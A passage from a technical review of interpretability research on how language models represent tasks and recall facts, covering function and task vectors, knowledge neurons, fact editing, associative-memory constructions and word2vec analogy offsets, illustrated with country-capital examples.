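| Prompts used | One set of examples | Average over many sets | One question with a solved example |
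| Where it goes | A middle layer | About a third of the way through | Last quarter of GPT-2 Medium |
| How it goes in | Replaces the stream | Added to the stream | Replaces feedforward outputs |

Adding a function vector in late layers has almost no effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers computations in the layers that follow, whereas the feedforward vector, which works best in late layers, changes the decoded token more directly. The size of the function vector could also explain its weak late effect. If the residual stream has a larger norm in late layers, a vector of fixed norm changes its direction less there. Repeating the test with larger vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

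*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives more direct evidence from Gemma 2-2B. The model had to complete abstract patterns of the form ABA. A function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. When the researchers also removed nine retrieval heads at the final position, the function vector raised accuracy to only 13%. The vector specified the pattern, but the model needed those heads to complete it.

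Completing such a pattern means copying an item from the prompt, so recalling a capital may depend on different components. These could include late feedforward layers. The function vector might cause those layers to write the vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted. Adding the capital function vector to GPT-J while removing those layers would test this.

Different attention heads appear to supply the task and the content. When *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) replaced the outputs of function-vector heads in translation prompts with those from another prompt, the answer's language changed for some language pairs. Replacing the outputs of concept induction heads changed the answer's meaning. This division resembles the separation between a relation and its subject.

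### Evidence from newer models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors of this kind in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average state at the final position on prompts with examples, minus the same average on prompts without examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the country-capital vector gave 66.5% accuracy on prompts worded like those it came from and 63.2% on prompts with other wordings.

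The small difference shows that the vector does not depend much on wording, but it is weaker evidence that the vector supplies the relation. Every prompt contained a word that names the task, such as "capital", so the vector might mostly have made the model answer in the right form.

Nadaf also concludes that function vectors can steer a model toward an answer that the logit lens cannot detect at any layer. This is doubtful for capitals. Even after successful steering, the lens placed the capital among the top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time at any layer, including the last, where the lens should show the model's own prediction. The two measures also differ, because steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens was applied only to the next one.

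### Antonyms and other two-way relations

Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not word-vector offsets like Paris minus France. Their evidence includes the effect of depth, the weaker results of substitutes with similar token scores, and the results on antonyms. One constant offset cannot turn "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big", but one function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on antonyms to 48.2%.

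However, an accuracy of 48.2% does not prove that the vector works in both directions. If the test used both words of each pair as inputs, a vector that turned "big" into "small" but not "small" into "big" could still be right half the time.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, provide the missing evidence. They gave Llama-7B examples that ran in both directions and extracted a task vector. For antonyms, the vector gave 73% accuracy, which is more than a one-way offset should achieve if both directions are equally common. For most other two-way tasks, a single vector did much worse than the full prompt:

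| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Vector, both ways | Full prompt, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Antonyms | 83% | – | 73% | 83% |

The letter task is the clearest example, because the model made no errors with the full prompt. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the correct case.

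Dong and colleagues suggest that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the originals. In a simplified transformer without nonlinear functions, one example can specify only a rank-one map, whose outputs all lie on one line. Suppose such a map sends x to y and y back to x. Both vectors then lie on that line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice returns x, so c² = 1, and the map can only leave x unchanged or reverse its sign.

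This would explain why antonyms are an exception, if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors along the relevant direction. However, Llama-7B is not linear, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. Full prompts also score lower on the mixed tasks, so those tasks are harder in general.

### A theory of how training produces the vector

Why would training lead to a vector that can be added to any query? *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, by Bu, Huang and colleagues, answers this for an idealised vocabulary. Each relation k has a task direction aₖ and a specific direction bₖ. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Apart from noise and unrelated meanings,

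query = 0.1aₖ ± bₖ

answer = aₖ ± bₖ

with the same sign in both. For capitals, aₖ would represent "capital", +bₖ what Poland and Warsaw have in common, and −bₖ what China and Beijing have in common. Adding aₖ to the query gives 1.1aₖ ± bₖ, which is close to the answer.

The table shows the effect on the scores for the query "Poland", with every token's vector scaled to length 1.

| Token | Score before adding aₖ | Score after |
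|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Warsaw | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Beijing | −0.64 | 0.07 |
| capital | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Adding the task vector changes the top-ranked word from "Poland" to "Warsaw", as in GPT-2 Medium. The vector raises the scores of "Warsaw" and "Beijing" by 0.71 each, so "Warsaw" ranks above "Beijing" only because the query already contains +bₖ.

The network that Bu and colleagues analyse has to supply aₖ. It computes

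h = W_V(α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ)

output = x + h/‖h‖

where x is the query, the t's are the tokens before it, the α's are attention weights and W_V is a learned matrix. Gradient descent trains W_V and the two matrices that determine the attention weights.

They compare two main kinds of training data: questions with answers, such as "What is the capital of Poland? Warsaw", and bare pairs, such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris China Beijing".

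### What the theorem states

Let d be the dimension of the vectors, N the number of training samples, K the number of relations, K′ the number of irrelevant tokens in the vocabulary, and M the number of tokens before the subject in a question. For a sufficiently large constant C and a permitted failure probability δ, the theorem assumes that

- d ≥ C M² log(K′²N²M²/δ)
- N ≥ C log(1/δ) times the larger of K and KK′/M
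- K ≥ C log(1/δ), and K′ is at least C times the larger of M and K
- the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most 1/(C√d).

It also requires small initial weights and suitable learning rates. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, training on questions and answers reaches a point at which, for a test prompt about relation k,

cos(h, aₖ) = Θ(1) and cos(h, u) = o(1)

for every other task direction, specific direction or irrelevant token u. In words, the similarity to the right task vector stays above some positive constant, while the similarity to everything else becomes negligible. If the test prompt has enough examples and little noise, the error rate can fall below any chosen level.

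After training on bare pairs, h also contains a substantial part of bₖ, and the error rate stays above a constant. This happens because specific directions in the examples sometimes match the one in the query, so training makes W_V pass them on. Suppose h is an equal mix of aₖ and bₖ, and the query is "China", or 0.1aₖ − bₖ. The output is then about 0.81aₖ − 0.29bₖ, so "capital" outscores "Beijing" by 0.81 to 0.78. In simulations, the error rate stayed at about 0.2 after training on bare pairs and fell to zero after training on questions.

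### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not explain why feedforward layers would write a relation vector, because the network it covers has no feedforward layers. Bu and colleagues use the name "MLP" for W_V, which is part of the attention layer. They fix the matrix that follows W_V to the identity, so that matrix has no effect. The attention layer adds a vector to the query, which makes the network a better model of function vectors than of the feedforward outputs in GPT-2 Medium.

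The training questions also already contain the task vector, since the word "capital" is represented as aₖ plus a little noise. The model only has to learn, through gradient descent, to find this token and pass it on. The same skill works on bare pairs because "Tokyo" and "Paris" contain aₖ too. The paper acknowledges that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted does not exactly match the model's representation of "capital".

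The theorem also limits each relation to two specific values, +bₖ and −bₖ, as if there were just two countries. The link between each country and its capital is built into the vocabulary, because both contain the same specific part. A real model has to learn this link for every country, and the theorem doesn't cover how. It also applies only to single-token answers.

The numerical conditions may matter less. The simulations used d = 3,000, N = 200, K′ = 100 and M = 30, but even with C = 1, the first condition would require d to be at least about 24,000. The result still appeared, so it probably holds in more cases than the proof covers, although the simulations included only two relations.

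### When training produces task vectors

Training on pairs seems to fail only in this setup. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on only input-output pairs, and task vectors formed. In one task, each prompt followed a different linear function. When a vector replaced the examples, a three-layer model's squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions.

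The task vectors appeared when each prompt began with a special token and nothing separated an input from its output. When Yang and colleagues put a separator between input and output, like the arrow used by Hendel and colleagues, they found no task vector. In deeper models, information about the task was often spread over several layers. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for working from a single vector made the vectors much stronger, so ordinary training does not always produce clean ones.

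In pretrained models, the attention heads that produce function vectors develop slowly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time, appeared around step 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until training ended. These step numbers are approximate because the paper examined only eight checkpoints.

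Whether a model has seen a task in training also matters. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting rolls of biased dice. For familiar tasks, the residual stream was approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is an average state, ν represents the current token and each θ is the vector for one task. The β's sum to one and roughly match the probability of each task given the prompt so far. If language models do the same, "Japan Tokyo France Paris" would produce a mixture of "capital" and "largest city", and "Australia Canberra" would shift the weight to "capital".

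For unfamiliar tasks, the models used directions almost perpendicular to the learned task vectors, but only after training on a wide enough range of tasks. A vector extracted for a new task may therefore not be a blend of the learned ones.

The account failed completely on a task in which a hidden string of balanced brackets was scattered among random tokens. The next bracket depends on the whole sequence of earlier ones, and Yan and colleagues found that no fixed vector for the task could summarise that sequence. Naming capitals is much easier to represent with a fixed vector because the answer for China does not depend on which countries came before it.

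## A shared rule or a separate entry for each fact?

A fixed vector can specify the task of naming capitals, but the model still has to know that Warsaw goes with Poland and Beijing with China. Either of two simple hypotheses could describe what a late feedforward layer contributes. On the rule hypothesis, the layer adds one vector o that serves every country. On the lookup hypothesis, its weights hold a separate entry for each country, and the remainder r(s) does the work. They make different predictions:

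| | Rule | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Country that never appeared in a sentence about capitals | Right answer, if other text has linked it to its capital | No entry, so only a guess |
| Rarely mentioned country | The usual push toward capitals, perhaps to the wrong one | A weak or missing entry |
| Change to a single fact | Changing o affects every country | One entry can change alone |
| Numbers to store in GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 per relation | Grows with the number of facts |

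The first row would make the cleanest test. One could remove every sentence that states Mongolia's capital from a model's training text, but keep the many others that mention both Mongolia and Ulaanbaatar.

The hypotheses are harder to tell apart on countries the model already knows. As Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, a neuron's behavior on any finite list of inputs can be written as a table of its activations, even if the neuron follows a simple rule. Calling a layer a lookup table therefore adds nothing unless the entries are independent of each other.

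### What a constant vector can hold

Suppose 248 countries have 248 different capitals. There are 248! ways to pair them, so specifying the correct pairing takes log₂(248!) ≈ 1,620 bits, or about 6.5 bits per country. The true figure is slightly lower because some capitals' names, such as Mexico City, reveal the country.

The relation vector is large enough to hold this much information, since 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each make 16,384 bits. The obstacle is that the vector is the same for every country. Number the countries so that country i has capital i. Let S(i, j) be the score that the residual stream x gives to capital j when the subject is country i, and let bⱼ be the amount that o adds to capital j. The selection condition then becomes

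S(i, i) + bᵢ > S(i, j) + bⱼ for every j other than i.

For any incorrect one-to-one pairing, we can add up these inequalities for the countries it gets wrong. Each b appears once on the left and once on the right, so they all cancel. The correct pairing therefore has a higher total score in S than the incorrect one.

This holds for every incorrect pairing. The scores from x alone are therefore enough to recover all 1,620 bits, by finding the pairing with the highest total. The vector o can correct a general bias toward famous capitals, but it contributes nothing to the pairing.

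The relation vector can, however, hold the list of capitals. If each capital were a single token, choosing 248 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take about 2,250 bits, which every country can share. The remaining 1,620 bits, which match each capital to its country, must lie in the vectors for countries and capitals, in the maps that attention heads apply, or in feedforward outputs that depend on the country.

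### Capitals and birth years

Capitals are a favourable case for the rule hypothesis. Text about Poland mentions Warsaw in sentences about politics, football and the weather, which gives the model many training examples from which to learn related vectors for the two words. Marie Curie and 1867 appear together in far fewer contexts, and 1867 is also the birth year of many other people.

The team at Google DeepMind describes a range of cases between memorisation and generalisation. In pure memorisation, known examples help with a new one only by showing which answers are common. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not reveal Donovan Mitchell's team. English plurals are memorisation with rules of thumb, because adding "s" usually works but "child" is an exception.

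As with plurals, a shared rule gives the right capital for some countries but not others. For example, choosing the city most closely associated with the country works for Poland but not for Australia. Birth years are closer to pure memorisation, so a constant vector's success on capitals is weak evidence about how models recall birth years.

Ravfogel and colleagues found similar evidence when they used linear maps to read answers from subject vectors. In two Llama models, the maps ranked the right answer first 85% to 86% of the time for languages a person speaks, but only 30% to 35% for places of birth. Part of the gap probably arises because a common language is easier to guess than a birthplace.

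### Neurons for single facts

The best-known evidence for separate entries comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). *Knowledge Neurons* studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks, on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. For each fact, it used gradients to estimate how much each feedforward neuron raised the answer's probability, then kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the fact.

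Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but this number means little because they adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts from different relations shared only 0.09 of these neurons on average, while two facts from the same relation shared 1.23, or about 30% of a fact's neurons. The rest were more specific. Some of the overlap within a relation may come from facts that have the same answer, such as the many countries located in Asia.

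Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Because the answer kept most of its probability without these neurons, they are at most part of an entry for that fact.

Dai and colleagues also collected texts from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that contained the subject, with a random word masked. A neuron that responded only to Ireland would not produce this difference. However, the comparison included no texts that paired the same relation with another subject, so it does not rule out a neuron that responds to "capital of" for any country.

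### What editing one fact can show

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reassess the view that feedforward weights store facts as key-value memories, and note that successful editing has made this view plausible. The editing method ROME, from the causal-tracing paper by Meng and colleagues, changes a single fact by adding a matrix u kᵀ to a layer's W₂. This changes the layer's output by (k·a)u, where a is the layer's activations. The edit has little effect on other subjects because k is chosen to match the activations for one subject and be nearly perpendicular to those for others.

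This shows that a feedforward layer can hold an entry for one subject, though it may not have held one before the edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could recall and edited each one at nine different layers.

ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, where tracing effects are strong on average, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

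Scores this close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to explain. The result is more convincing because it also held when Hase and colleagues erased or strengthened facts and when they used other editing methods. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates in others.

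### How early layers look up an athlete's sport

Nanda and colleagues searched for the original entries directly by studying how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. This task is close to pure memorisation because most names give little clue to the sport. They isolated five early feedforward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that turn the combined embeddings of a first name and surname into a representation of the sport. These layers alone gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

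The lookup cannot be linear. For any linear function f of the two name embeddings,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

If the two basketball players on the left score highly for basketball, at least one of the invented people on the right must too. The network therefore needs neurons that respond to particular combinations of names.

The Google DeepMind team tested the simplest version, in which one neuron detects "Michael" together with "Jordan" and writes everything the model knows about him. If that were right, the same neurons would matter for every fact about Jordan. The team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the effect on nine facts about him. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another, except for the years of his draft and an Olympic appearance. Cutting the connections between the five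 layers also reduced accuracy, so the layers build the result together.

One neuron did have a clear role. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It worked partly by amplifying evidence of baseball from earlier layers. Such a neuron fits neither hypothesis well, because it helps the model recall the answer for many subjects, but only those that share the same answer.

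The study supports storage by subject, but the entries seem to be spread over many neurons. The team could not read them, perhaps partly because they hold so little information. Assigning one of three sports to 1,500 athletes takes at most about 2,400 bits, while the five layers contain over 250 million weights. All five layers act early and at the athlete's name, so the result is compatible with later layers adding a constant vector at the final position.

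### How weights can store arbitrary pairs

A single matrix can store many unrelated pairs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse the construction

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

where eᵢ is the vector for subject i and uᵢ is the vector for its answer, all of length 1. Multiplying W by Poland's vector gives Warsaw's vector plus each other answer's vector, scaled by the dot product between its subject and Poland. If all the subject vectors are at right angles, these extra terms vanish, but only d such vectors fit in d dimensions.

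Random vectors allow far more pairs. In 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03. Each of the other stored pairs then changes a wrong answer's score by about 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.001, with a random sign. These errors typically add up to about 0.1 for 10,000 pairs and about 1 for a million pairs, while the right answer's score is 1. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d², up to logarithmic factors, if each subject has a different answer. A feedforward layer with m neurons can store about md pairs.

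They then prove that a one-layer transformer can answer prompts containing a subject, a relation and irrelevant tokens in two ways. In one construction, attention adds the subject's and relation's vectors, and a feedforward layer maps each sum to its answer. This is a pure lookup table, with one entry for every combination of subject and relation.

The other construction uses only attention. Each subject's vector promotes its answers for every relation, and each relation's vector promotes every answer that relation can have. For Poland's capital, "Poland" might add 1 to the scores of "Warsaw" and "Polish", while "capital" adds 1 to "Warsaw", "Beijing" and every other capital, so only "Warsaw" scores 2. The relation adds the same vector for every subject, and the pairings of subjects with answers are stored entirely in the subjects' vectors. This closely resembles the additive pattern that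 Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, although the proof assumes that no token answers two different relations.

In experiments with random facts, the number of facts a trained model could store grew linearly with its total number of parameters. Models could make up for a smaller feedforward layer with more attention parameters, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and relation. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) found that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent can reach the best possible scaling, but only in part of the range it tested.

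The split between shared and specific information also appears in a lower bound. For S subjects, R relations, D possible answers per relation and a vocabulary of V tokens, Nichani and colleagues prove that perfect recall of random facts takes at least

S·R·log D + (1 − c)·R·D·log(V/D)

bits, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and S is sufficiently large compared with D. The first term covers which answer belongs to each subject, and it grows with every new subject. The second covers which tokens are possible answers to each relation, and it does not depend on the number of subjects.

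Models may learn the shared part first. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention model with many more subjects than relations, predictions depend only on the relation at one stage of training. Asked for the capital of France, the model would give a random country's capital. In an experiment with eight possible answers per relation, the loss stayed for a while near log 8, the loss from guessing evenly among them, and then fell to zero. If language models learn in this order, they could still be guessing the capitals of countries that are rare in the training text.

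### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

In Ravfogel and colleagues' selection mechanism, each subject's embedding is a stack of blocks, one per relation. Each block contains a code v of +1s and −1s for the answer. With N subjects, each code must have 6 log₂ N numbers, or about 48 for 248 countries.

Attention brings together the subject's stack and the number j of the requested relation. For each block ℓ, the feedforward network then computes

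ReLU(v − 2|ℓ − j|) − ReLU(−v − 2|ℓ − j|)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the requested block, the subtracted amount is zero and the result is v. In every other block it is at least 2, so both terms are zero. The network needs no information about individual subjects, and adding a subject means adding an embedding.

The construction still has to store the facts, but it stores them in the embedding table instead of the layer's weights. This reduces the width the model needs. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, trained models needed 128 dimensions to learn every fact when they could adjust the embeddings, and 512 when the embeddings were random and fixed.

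Ravfogel and colleagues also give a simpler construction for relations whose answers do not overlap, and it is the rule hypothesis in its purest form. The vectors have two parts:

Poland = (p, 0), capital of = (0, c), Warsaw = (p, c)

Adding the relation's vector to Poland's gives exactly Warsaw's vector, without a feedforward layer. This works because the vectors for Poland and Warsaw share the code p. Training could plausibly produce such a code for words that share many contexts. But the vector for the year 1867 would need to contain the codes of everyone born that year, and those codes would interfere with each other as their number grew.

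Errors can help identify which mechanism a model uses. When embeddings were too small to hold all the facts, the trained models usually named another attribute of the right subject, like answering "Polish" for Poland's capital. At 59% accuracy, 84% of errors were of this kind, compared with 39% in a model with fixed random embeddings and similar accuracy. The failed transplants in GPT-2 Medium produced different errors. The model usually repeated the country and sometimes named an unrelated city.

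### Learning to use facts that are already stored

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) keep the facts in the feedforward layer and study how attention learns to use them. Each prompt gives two subjects with their answers and then a third subject, without naming the relation.

The feedforward layer is a fixed memory that takes any two parts of a fact (subject, relation or answer) and supplies the third. It has three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. The neuron that produces the answer adds 1 for the subject and 1 for any relation that links the pair, then squares the sum. Given "Poland" and "capital of", the neuron for Poland and Warsaw receives 1 + 1 and outputs 4 for "Warsaw". "Beijing" scores only 2, with 1 from a neuron that matches only "Poland" and 1 from a neuron that matches only "capital of".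 Without the squaring, both answers would score 2.

This version would need 184,512 neurons for 248 countries and capitals, 45 times as many as one layer of GPT-2 Medium has. Huang and colleagues note that the memory can be much smaller if the embeddings are not at right angles.

Attention only has to learn how to combine the examples. After training, it gives equal weight to the subject and answer within each example but different weights to the two examples. The number of training prompts needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and eight prompts were often enough in experiments. However, the training also supplied the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the partly trained model could not exceed one-third accuracy.

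The constructions put the shared and specific parts in different places:

| Construction | Same for every subject | Specific to a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, with feedforward layer | Attention that finds the subject and relation | Feedforward weights |
| Nichani and colleagues, attention only | Vector that promotes the relation's answers | Answers that the subject promotes through attention |
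| Ravfogel and colleagues, selection | Feedforward network that picks a block | Blocks in the subject's embedding |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, addition | Relation's vector | Code common to subject and answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention that combines the examples | Feedforward neurons |

Since all of them can recall facts perfectly, accuracy alone cannot show which one a language model resembles.

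### A mixed account and its predictions

The evidence best fits a combination of the two hypotheses. Early feedforward layers and attention heads supply information about the subject, including some that favours its own capital. A component that depends on the relation but hardly on the subject then selects from this information, either by adding a constant vector or by passing on one part of it.

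This account predicts that two kinds of damage would cause different errors. Weakening the subject's information should make the model output the wrong capitals. Weakening the selection should make it output "Poland" or "Polish" instead of "Warsaw", with similar errors for most other countries. If the late layer were only a lookup table, damage to it could remove individual facts without affecting the rest of the relation. That would be impossible if the layer held only a shared rule.

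Once a model has rich subject vectors, a few examples of a new relation should also teach it to answer for countries outside the examples, as long as the vectors already contain the information. But a new country would need its own training text, however well the model knew the relation. Pure lookup predicts no transfer between countries, and a rule by itself does not explain why each new country needs its own training text.

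A third test would edit an early layer so that the model gives Kraków as Poland's capital, then insert a relation vector recorded before the edit. Under the mixed account, the model should still answer "Kraków", because the old vector only selects from the subject's new information. If the vector instead contained Poland's own entry, it would push the answer back toward "Warsaw".

The edit to OLMo-2 7B described earlier, which removed rarely used weights, is another way to test for a shared rule. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that weights supporting shared computation matter to many examples. The edit should therefore destroy the pairings of specific subjects with their answers before it destroys the model's ability to choose the right class of answer. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell sharply after the edit. If the wrong answers were still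 names of executives, the shared part had survived.

The boundary between shared and specific information may not match the boundary between early and late layers. Niwa and colleagues' results on football teams suggest that late feedforward layers can do more than promote a class. For capitals, the late layers might add the same vector for most countries and a correction for exceptions such as Australia. The remainder r(s) should then be largest for countries whose capital is not the city most closely associated with them.

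## Is it the same thing as a word2vec analogy?

The best-known result of word2vec is also a vector that turns any country into its capital. Merullo and colleagues named their mechanism after it, but they claim only a qualitative similarity. If the relation vector were an analogy offset, it should point in the same direction as Warsaw minus Poland, belong to the same vector space, come from the same patterns in the training text, and succeed and fail on the same relations.

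### The analogy test

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained a model called skip-gram to predict the words within ten positions of a given word. They used its word vectors to answer questions such as "Which word is to 'small' as 'biggest' is to 'big'?" To do this, they computed biggest − big + small and, excluding the three words in the question, chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result.

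The test has 8,869 semantic questions, on topics such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 grammar questions. Skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly. Vectors from an older kind of neural language model, trained on the same text, scored 23% and 53%.

The semantic score mostly measures a single relation, because capitals make up 56.72% of the semantic questions, according to Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. The idea of an analogy as a parallelogram is older than word2vec. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) trace it to cognitive science in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, and report that it fits human judgments of some relations much better than others.

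### What happens when the input words stay in

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used three sets of skip-gram vectors to test what the offset itself contributes. Without the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers, the method almost never worked. The nearest word was the question's third word in 93% of cases and its second word in another 5%, so the answer to "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" would usually be "Oslo".

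Leaving those words out means that some questions can be answered correctly without the offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun gave the right answer 70% of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Averaged over all relations, the full method scored 60% on Linzen's main set of vectors and the nearest neighbour alone scored 24%, so the offset helps, but it accounts for much less than the full 60%.

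Some geometry explains why the input word is so hard to beat. Suppose Warsaw − Poland = r + e, where r is the part that every country shares and e is particular to Poland and at right angles to r. Let f be the fraction of the difference's squared length that comes from r. If we add λr to Poland, the squared distance from the result is

- (1 − λ)²|r|² + |e|² to Warsaw
- λ²|r|² to Poland

The result is closer to Warsaw only if λ > 1/(2f). At the offset's natural length (λ = 1), the shared part must make up more than half of the difference. If it makes up a quarter, the offset must be more than twice its natural length.

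This harder version of the test applies to a language model, because "Poland" remains a possible output. The most common failure of the transplants in GPT-2 Medium was that the input word stayed on top, as in Linzen's literal test. But a transformer is not restricted to λ = 1. Training can lengthen the vector, or several layers can add it in turn, which may be why replacing one feedforward output raised the capital's rank without putting it first.

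Linzen also reversed the questions. Skip-gram scored 90% on common capitals in the original direction, from capital to country, but 53% from country to capital, which is the direction GPT-2 has to go. A consistent offset should work equally well both ways, since reversing the question only changes the offset's sign. The changes in accuracy correlated with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), so the arrangement of nearby words probably explains much of the difference.

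### Do they have the same origin in training?

The main explanation for analogy offsets starts from how often words occur near each other. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, use a known property of skip-gram, which learns a word vector and a separate context vector for every word. If training fits the data perfectly, then

x·w = PMI(x, w) − log k

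where x is the vector of one word, w is the context vector of another and k is a constant of the training method. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is log[p(x, w)/(p(x)p(w))]. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

Subtracting the equation for "Poland" from the one for "Warsaw" removes everything that depends only on w:

(Warsaw − Poland)·w = log[p(w | Warsaw)/p(w | Poland)]

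Suppose "mayor" is eight times as likely near "Warsaw" as near "Poland", and eight times as likely near "Beijing" as near "China". Then the vector offsets Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China have the same dot product with the context vector for "mayor", ln 8 or about 2.1. If the ratios match for every word in the vocabulary, and the context vectors span the space, the two offsets must be identical.

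In real text, the ratios do not match for every word. "Vistula", the river that runs through Warsaw, might be three times as likely near "Warsaw" as near "Poland", but about equally rare near "Beijing" and "China". Words like this produce the part of the offset that is specific to one country.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, under several further assumptions, word pairs can share an exact offset only if PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) is the same for every pair, because this sum determines the distance between the two words in a pair. In trained vectors, this sum correlated with the corresponding measure of distance at just above 0.5, so the exact theory describes real vectors only roughly. A rival theory derives analogies from words that paraphrase each other, but *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) disputes it.

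Why would the ratios match in the first place? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that words have attributes, and that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, every attribute is +1 or −1, and the PMI of two words is, apart from a constant,

γ₁α₁β₁ + γ₂α₂β₂ + …

where the α's are the first word's attributes, the β's are the second word's, and each γ is the strength of an attribute. Vectors with the coordinates √γ₁α₁, √γ₂α₂ and so on reproduce this sum exactly. If the first attribute separates capitals from countries and the second separates Europe from Asia, the vectors are:

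| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | √γ₁ | √γ₂ |
| Poland | −√γ₁ | √γ₂ |
| Beijing | √γ₁ | −√γ₂ |
| China | −√γ₁ | −√γ₂ |

Subtracting a country's vector from its capital's always gives (2√γ₁, 0). With as many dimensions as attributes, the analogies are perfect in this model. They also still work with noise and when the vocabulary contains only a small fraction of the possible attribute combinations. In one simulation, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15% of 4,096 artificial words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table, and the analogies still worked very well.

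In their most relevant experiment, they built vectors from counts of how often words occur together in Wikipedia, after setting the count to zero for every pair in the relation under test. For capitals, this removes all direct evidence that "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together. Accuracy fell very little, because the two words share so many other neighbours.

This is close to the best test for telling a shared rule from stored facts, which would be to train a model on text that never names Mongolia's capital and check whether the rule still produces it. The shared rule works for word vectors. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a language model's feedforward vector.

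Part of the explanation does carry over to language models. Ignoring a constant, a logit is the logarithm of a next-token probability. So if h₁ and h₂ are the normalised final states after two prompts, and u is the unembedding row for a token w,

u·(h₁ − h₂) = log[p(w | prompt 1)/p(w | prompt 2)] + a constant

Prompts whose next-token probabilities differ by the same ratios should therefore have final states that differ by roughly the same vector. But this argument covers only whole prompts and the end of the network, so it doesn't explain why a feedforward layer would add the difference in layer 19. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* doesn't explain this either, because its theory builds the offsets into the vocabulary from the start. It is plausible that word2vec's offsets and the feedforward layer's vector have a shared origin, but this hasn't been tested.

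### Does the vector point the same way?

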